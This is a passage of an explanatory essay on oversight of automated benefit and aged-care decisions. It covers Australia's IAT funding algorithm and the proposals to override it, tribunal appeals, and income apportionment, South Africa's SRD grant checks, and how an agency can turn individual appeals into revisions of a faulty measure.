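|---|---|---|
| Reviews that affirmed or changed a decision | 224 | 59% |
| All finalised requests | 606 | 22% |
| All requests | 989 | 13% |
| All assessments in five months | about 83,000 | 0.16% |

None of these is an error rate. The first probably overstates the error rate, because people are more likely to request a review when they have good reason to think the result is wrong. The last probably understates it, because it counts everyone who did not complain as correctly assessed, including people who were too ill to complain or did not know they could. It also leaves out requests still awaiting a decision.

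The review outcomes are also ambiguous. A reviewer presumably has to apply the same criteria as the delegate, so an affirmed decision may show only that the algorithm followed the Rules. A changed decision might mean that the assessor recorded something wrongly or that the person's health had since worsened. People may have withdrawn their requests because they accepted the result, got a new assessment or gave up.

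Ageing Australia, which represents aged-care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The examples could help the department find faults, but they can't show how common incorrect results are, because providers chose them. The Ombudsman later investigated but did not estimate how common incorrect results were or test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct.

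To estimate an error rate, the department could draw several hundred assessments at random and ask two clinicians to classify each person without seeing the algorithm's result or each other's. If the clinicians agreed with each other much more often than with the algorithm, that would be good evidence of a fault.

### The government's case

The department's main argument is consistency. The algorithm gives the same level to everyone with the same answers, whereas an override could favour people with a generous assessor or a persuasive family.

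Limited funds make this a question of fairness between applicants. Suppose a region has $2 million for home care, enough for 100 people at $20,000 each. If assessors raise 20 people's funding by $5,000 each, the extra $100,000 leaves five other people with nothing. Those five may have greater needs than some of the 20, but they have no assessor to argue for them.

This is a good reason to control overrides, but a weaker reason to ban them. Assessors still fill in the questionnaire, and two assessors may describe the same person differently. Without an override, a generous assessor can record that Tran "cannot" dress himself instead of "can with difficulty", which would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason. The algorithm can also be consistently wrong about people with an unusual combination of problems, so they all lose out equally.

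Even with a limited budget, the government could allow exceptions to the algorithm's results, by setting money aside for them or having a second official approve them. It would then have to say how much it was willing to spend on correcting results, which it can avoid while the algorithm's results are final.

### Proposals for restoring human judgement

Criticism of the tool grew during 2026, and the government, Parliament and the Ombudsman proposed different remedies. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

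| Remedy | Who could change the result? | When? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the answers | The algorithm, by recalculating | An answer is wrong | Available |
| Escalation pathway | Not settled | Complex or exceptional cases | Expected in January 2027 |
| Override bill | Assessors | They judge that the tool got the person's needs wrong | Passed the Senate, not yet law |
| Ombudsman's proposal | Assessment delegates | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
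| Senate committee's interim report | Assessors | Not specified | Recommendation |

Correcting an answer helps if the assessor wrongly recorded that Tran can shower alone, but not if every answer is accurate and the algorithm still gives him too little support. Suppose his disease is progressing so fast that he will need help with dressing within two months. He can dress himself today, so the assessor would have to record something false to get him more support now.

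In June 2026 the government made one exception for a fast-moving illness, announcing a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease after the IAT repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Priority affects how soon people get care and is set by a separate algorithm from funding, so the pathway does not let anyone change a funding level. It also does not cover people with other diseases that progress as quickly.

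The escalation pathway could cover such people, but accounts of it differ. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised human oversight of contested decisions. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes human intervention in "outlier" cases. But according to Liao, assessors could change only the system's inputs, and the algorithm would still make the final funding decision. If so, the pathway would be little more than another way to correct the answers. Its value will also depend on who can classify a case as an outlier. If the software does this, it may not flag a person whom the algorithm has misclassified with high confidence, because the case may look ordinary.

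The override bill would go further by letting qualified assessors change the result in any case, requiring decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and giving a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the result was wrong. The Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it. The governing Labor Party voted against it, but it passed the Senate on 2 July 2026 (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026).

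The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, according to Andrew Wallace MP's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*. Labor has a majority there, and no House vote has been reported. On 18 August the Senate went further and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the IAT, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but such a motion does not change the law.

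According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors override the tool when it has understated a person's needs or priority. If they can override it only in that case, they could raise funding but not lower it, so overrides could only increase the total cost. The government's concern about limited funds would then be much stronger than if assessors could correct mistakes in both directions.

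The Ombudsman published his report on the IAT on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision. Delegates already sign the decisions. They could compare cases from several assessors, which might keep exceptions more consistent than under the bill, but they would usually not have met the older person.

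His second ground is much broader than his first. Clinicians can argue from evidence about whether a result is clinically inappropriate. But more help would be in the best interests of almost anyone who needs care, so the second ground could apply to nearly every applicant unless the law defined it more narrowly. The department did not accept the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process instead.

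In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for people entering hospitals and residential homes too early (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

The committee's claim about delays needs some caution. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national auditor (ANAO). This was before the override limits began, and most of these people had not yet reached the algorithm. Showing that the scoring caused extra hospital admissions would require comparing people who received too low a level with similar people who received the right one.

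Yesil supports giving assessors an override but points out that this would not fix the algorithm. If the regression equations give too little weight to frequent falls, assessors would have to notice and correct the result for each person who falls often. Tran might get the right level because his assessor asked about the bruise on his arm, while a neighbour with a busier assessor might stay on the lower one.

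## How can individual objections lead to a change in the measure itself?

Like an assessor's override, a successful appeal usually corrects only one person's result. Suppose Ines Varga wins a review because her October pay included September's overtime. She gets her supplement, but the agency still counts pay by the date of payment, so the next shift worker will have the same problem.

The reviewing officer can change Varga's result, but only the policy staff responsible for the income test can change how it counts overtime. Those staff may never hear about her review. *Measure-level escalation* means telling them about the possible problem with the test, with evidence that it affects other people.

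### Why successful appeals can leave a fault in place

Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions in a year. People appeal 300 of them, and reviewers reverse 180. Managers might conclude that few people were unhappy and that the appeals corrected most of the mistakes.

Auditors then pick 400 of the 9,700 unappealed decisions at random and find that 20 are wrong, or 5 per cent. At that rate, about 485 unappealed decisions would be wrong. With a sample of only 400, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

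| | Decisions | Wrong | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 300 | 180 | |
| Not appealed | 9,700 | about 485 | 320 to 740 |
| All | 10,000 | about 665 | 500 to 920 |

Appeals therefore corrected only about 27 per cent of the errors, and the true share is probably between 20 and 36 per cent.

Of the 20 errors, 14 were wrongful refusals. The other 6 were wrongful payments, which people rarely appeal. The auditors had to judge each file by the statute's aim because, under the income test, refusals that ignored rent would have counted as correct.

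The agency may also have a financial reason to keep the measure as it is. If all 180 reversed decisions were refusals, conceding them costs 72,000 a month in supplements. The audit suggests that the agency wrongly refused about 340 other people, and paying them would cost another 136,000 a month. Stopping the wrongful payments would recover less than half of that.

### What agencies do with tribunal rulings

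The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies respond when people challenge their decisions at a tribunal. In *merits review*, the tribunal makes the decision again and can consider new evidence, whereas a court usually checks only whether the decision was lawful. The agencies, which deal with workers' compensation, immigration, disability support and benefits, together accounted for about 96 per cent of new tribunal cases in the 11 months to May 2024.

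About three-quarters of the workers' compensation and disability-planning cases settle before the tribunal rules, as do up to 81 per cent of benefit cases that reach a second review. None of the four agencies put much effort into finding out why. The disability agency said that applicants often supply new information once a case has begun. The Ombudsman replied that settlements could also mean that the original decisions were flawed, or that the agency had not explained what evidence people needed.

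When an agency loses at the tribunal, it usually carries out the ruling and takes no further action. Staff rarely appealed a ruling they thought was wrong unless it had wider implications, and they rarely started test cases to settle a doubtful point of law. This saves money when a dispute concerns only one person's facts. But when the dispute is about the measure, the agency may end up applying one rule to people who appeal and another to everyone else.

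In the Robodebt scheme, tribunal members ruled against debts that relied on averaged income, but the government neither changed the method nor asked a court to decide whether it was lawful. The royal commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or passing on the legal principles in them.

Some agencies now do better at learning from individual rulings. Comcare, the workers' compensation agency, keeps a register of lessons, and its lawyers consider after each adverse ruling whether the scheme should change. Services Australia tags tribunal outcomes with keywords and sends the policy department every ruling that changes a decision. However, the Ombudsman could not tell from the agency's records whether staff discussions of significant cases affected everyday decisions.

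Comcare's open tribunal cases fell from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. That is good for people waiting for an answer, but it doesn't show that first decisions improved, because an agency can also reduce its caseload by settling faster. The Ombudsman warned that staff may manipulate a measure once it becomes a target.

He recommended that senior executives receive a quarterly report on trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements. The tribunal that opened in October 2024 has stronger powers than its predecessor. It can tell ministers about systemic problems, and most other members must take into account the decisions its Guidance and Appeals Panel makes on significant issues.

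### When the agency thinks the tribunal is wrong

A tribunal can also be wrong, so an agency needs a way to dispute a ruling without ignoring it. Australia's long dispute over "income apportionment" shows how this can work.

Until 2020, officials calculated some benefit debts by spreading a person's pay across more than one fortnight. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* dates the practice from the early 1990s, calls it a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" and puts the median affected debt at $330. Up to 3 million people had such debts, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026).

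The department adopted a different method for recalculating the old debts, but a tribunal ruling in August 2024 cast doubt on that method too. The department said it would keep to its own reading of the law. Matthew Chaplin, whose debt was at issue, then appealed. While a court considered the case, the Department of Social Services effectively paused reviews and new debts of this kind, but people with compelling personal reasons could ask for their reviews to go ahead.

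In June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously accepted the department's reading. According to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*, if officials know someone received income but can't tell when the person earned it, they must count it in the fortnight in which they can show it arrived.

The department was right about the law, but it was Chaplin who took the question to the courts. The Ombudsman suggests that agencies could pay for the other side's lawyers in a test case, as the Australian tax office has done since the mid-1990s. That would settle a disputed measure better than waiting for someone with a small debt to sue.

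### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million working-age adults. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving income or financial support, with a threshold of R624 a month.

Software checks this by looking for applicants' names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and by checking how much money arrived in their bank accounts that month. Suppose a man has no earnings, but his sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit puts him over the threshold, so he does not get the grant.

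In January 2025 the Gauteng High Court, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), declared both checks invalid. It held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. A one-off gift is neither, but the bank check could not distinguish such gifts from either. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly.

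The judge also concluded that the government had kept using the checks in order to reduce the number of recipients and save money, and that this breached the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. The government said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and error. The mismatch between deposits and income is the stronger ground, because it does not depend on the government's motive.

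Appeals could do little to expose the mismatch, because the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence. The man in the example could not have shown that the R700 was for medicine. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, and the court struck out the bar on new evidence.

The lawyer for the two organisations that brought the SRD grant case said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). In the example of Varga's agency, 60 per cent of appeals succeeded. A faulty measure can produce either result, depending on whether the appeal considers facts that the measure leaves out. The lawyer also said that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants. A random audit of refusals would give a more reliable figure.

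The organisations had proposed a milder remedy in case the judge would not strike down the bank check. The government would have had six months to report on how it would fix specific faults, such as counting money twice when it moves within a household. Officials would have ignored the check's results until the court was satisfied. The judge struck the check down. He also gave the government four months to produce plans for raising the grant and paying approved applicants on time, although it had asked for about two years.

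The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government argued that the system covers about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human checks would cause "administrative paralysis". The government estimated that the changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the threshold rise. It had earlier estimated that leaving one-off payments out of "income" would cost up to R60 billion a year, a figure the High Court considered speculative.

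The organisations' lawyer replied that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should openly change who is eligible. This answers the argument about cost well, because voters and Parliament can debate a lower threshold but may never learn that a bank check counts money for medicine as income. It does not answer the argument about scale, since officials would still need a quick way to check millions of incomes.

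The appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and says it cannot finalise a replacement policy until the court decides.

### From complaints to a new measure

Varga's agency could find a fault like this without a lawsuit if it connected its appeals, overrides and audits. It would first code every override, settlement and reversal by cause. Suppose 110 of the 180 reversals involve pay recorded in the wrong month, mostly among shift workers. The test may disadvantage shift workers, or they may appeal more often because they have a union that helps them.

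The random audit helps distinguish between these explanations. If 12 of the 20 errors it found also involve misdated pay, the fault affects people who never appealed. It would account for about 290 errors among the 9,700 unappealed decisions, with a plausible range of 170 to 500.

The agency would then try other measures on the same 400 claims, so that a difference in results can't come from a difference in claimants. The last column uses the earlier values of 1,000 for the harm of a wrongful refusal and 400 for that of a wrongful payment.

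| Measure | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's pay, by date paid | 14 | 6 | 16,400 |
| Last month's pay, by date worked | 6 | 2 | 6,800 |
| Pay by date worked, after rent | 1 | 11 | 5,400 |

Counting pay by the date of work gives the fewest errors, and deducting rent as well gives the least harm. But deducting rent reduces harm by only 1,400, or 3.50 per claim, so collecting everyone's rent details is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. These numbers are small, and the agency should repeat the comparison on new claims before choosing.

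Someone then has to respond. When Services Australia warned in 2021 about replacing "must" with "may" in the welfare penalty law, the employment department restated its position and the matter ended there. Varga's agency could give the head of policy 60 days to change the test or publish her reasons for keeping it. If she did neither, the question would go to the agency's head.

Some faults are too serious to wait 60 days. The agency could decide in advance to suspend the test if the low end of the plausible range for the rate of wrongful refusals is above 2 per cent. Fourteen in 400 is 3.5 per cent, with a range of 2.1 to 5.8, so the low end is just above the limit and the agency would suspend this test. Officials would then stop refusing claims based on the test alone.

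An agency that suspends a measure also needs a fallback. Australia could pause its debt reviews without cutting anyone's income, but a benefit office that suspends its only test may be unable to pay anybody. The South African government's lawyers warned that payments would stop if the court changed the checks. Varga's agency could avoid a stoppage by paying claims near the threshold until the new test is ready.

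The last step is to reopen past decisions. The agency should search its own records for misdated pay, because most people affected don't know anything went wrong. It can do this only if it has kept the data and the version of the test used for each decision. Albiston and colleagues describe preserving such evidence as a core problem in designing accountable software.

In Australia, people whose debts may have been affected by income apportionment can apply for up to $600 per debt, but the average debt is 19 years old, and many people may not realise they qualify. The government also raised the limit for waiving small debts to $250. National Legal Aid's *NLA Statement Income Apportionment Announcement* says this change should result in 1.2 million debts being waived or not raised in 2025–26. A general waiver can help people who never complained, though it also cancels some debts that were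 correct.

### Does revision destroy consistency?

An agency that keeps changing its measure may treat similar people differently. Someone refused in May could qualify in June with the same pay and rent. Staff would have to keep learning new rules, and claimants could not plan around them.

Frequent revision could also mean reacting to chance. Even if the true error rate stayed at 5 per cent, repeated audits of 400 decisions would find anything from about 12 to 29 errors. Managers who revised the test after every bad result would often do so when the error rate had not changed.

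A published schedule answers most of this objection. The agency could change the test only in January, announce the new version three months earlier along with the audit results, and apply it to every claim made that year. People with the same circumstances would then get the same result all year. The agency could also run the old and new tests on one sample of claims to keep results comparable with earlier years, which would cost much less than running both on every claim.

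Medical device regulators have a similar idea. Albiston and colleagues point to predetermined change control plans, which set out how to assess changes to a device's software and when those changes require recertification.

A measure can also become inconsistent if it is left unchanged. In August 2022, South Africa's government set its threshold at R624, the food poverty line it was using at the time. By August 2026 the line had risen to R855, so the threshold was only 73 per cent of it. Someone just under the threshold in 2022 whose income had since kept pace with the poverty line would no longer qualify.

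The Gauteng High Court quoted a 2009 ruling on Johannesburg's free water policy, in which the Constitutional Court warned against a policy "set in stone and never revisited". The residents in that case had complained that the city kept amending its policy during the lawsuit, but the Constitutional Court replied that the revisions had improved it.

A yearly review can become a formality if the agency always keeps the test, so the audit results need to be public. The agency can't reopen every old decision whenever it finds a slightly better measure, or no decision would ever be final. It could reopen decisions only when the old test was unlawful or had passed the suspension limit, and otherwise apply the new test from January. Someone refused in December would then have to claim again, and the agency should write to tell her.
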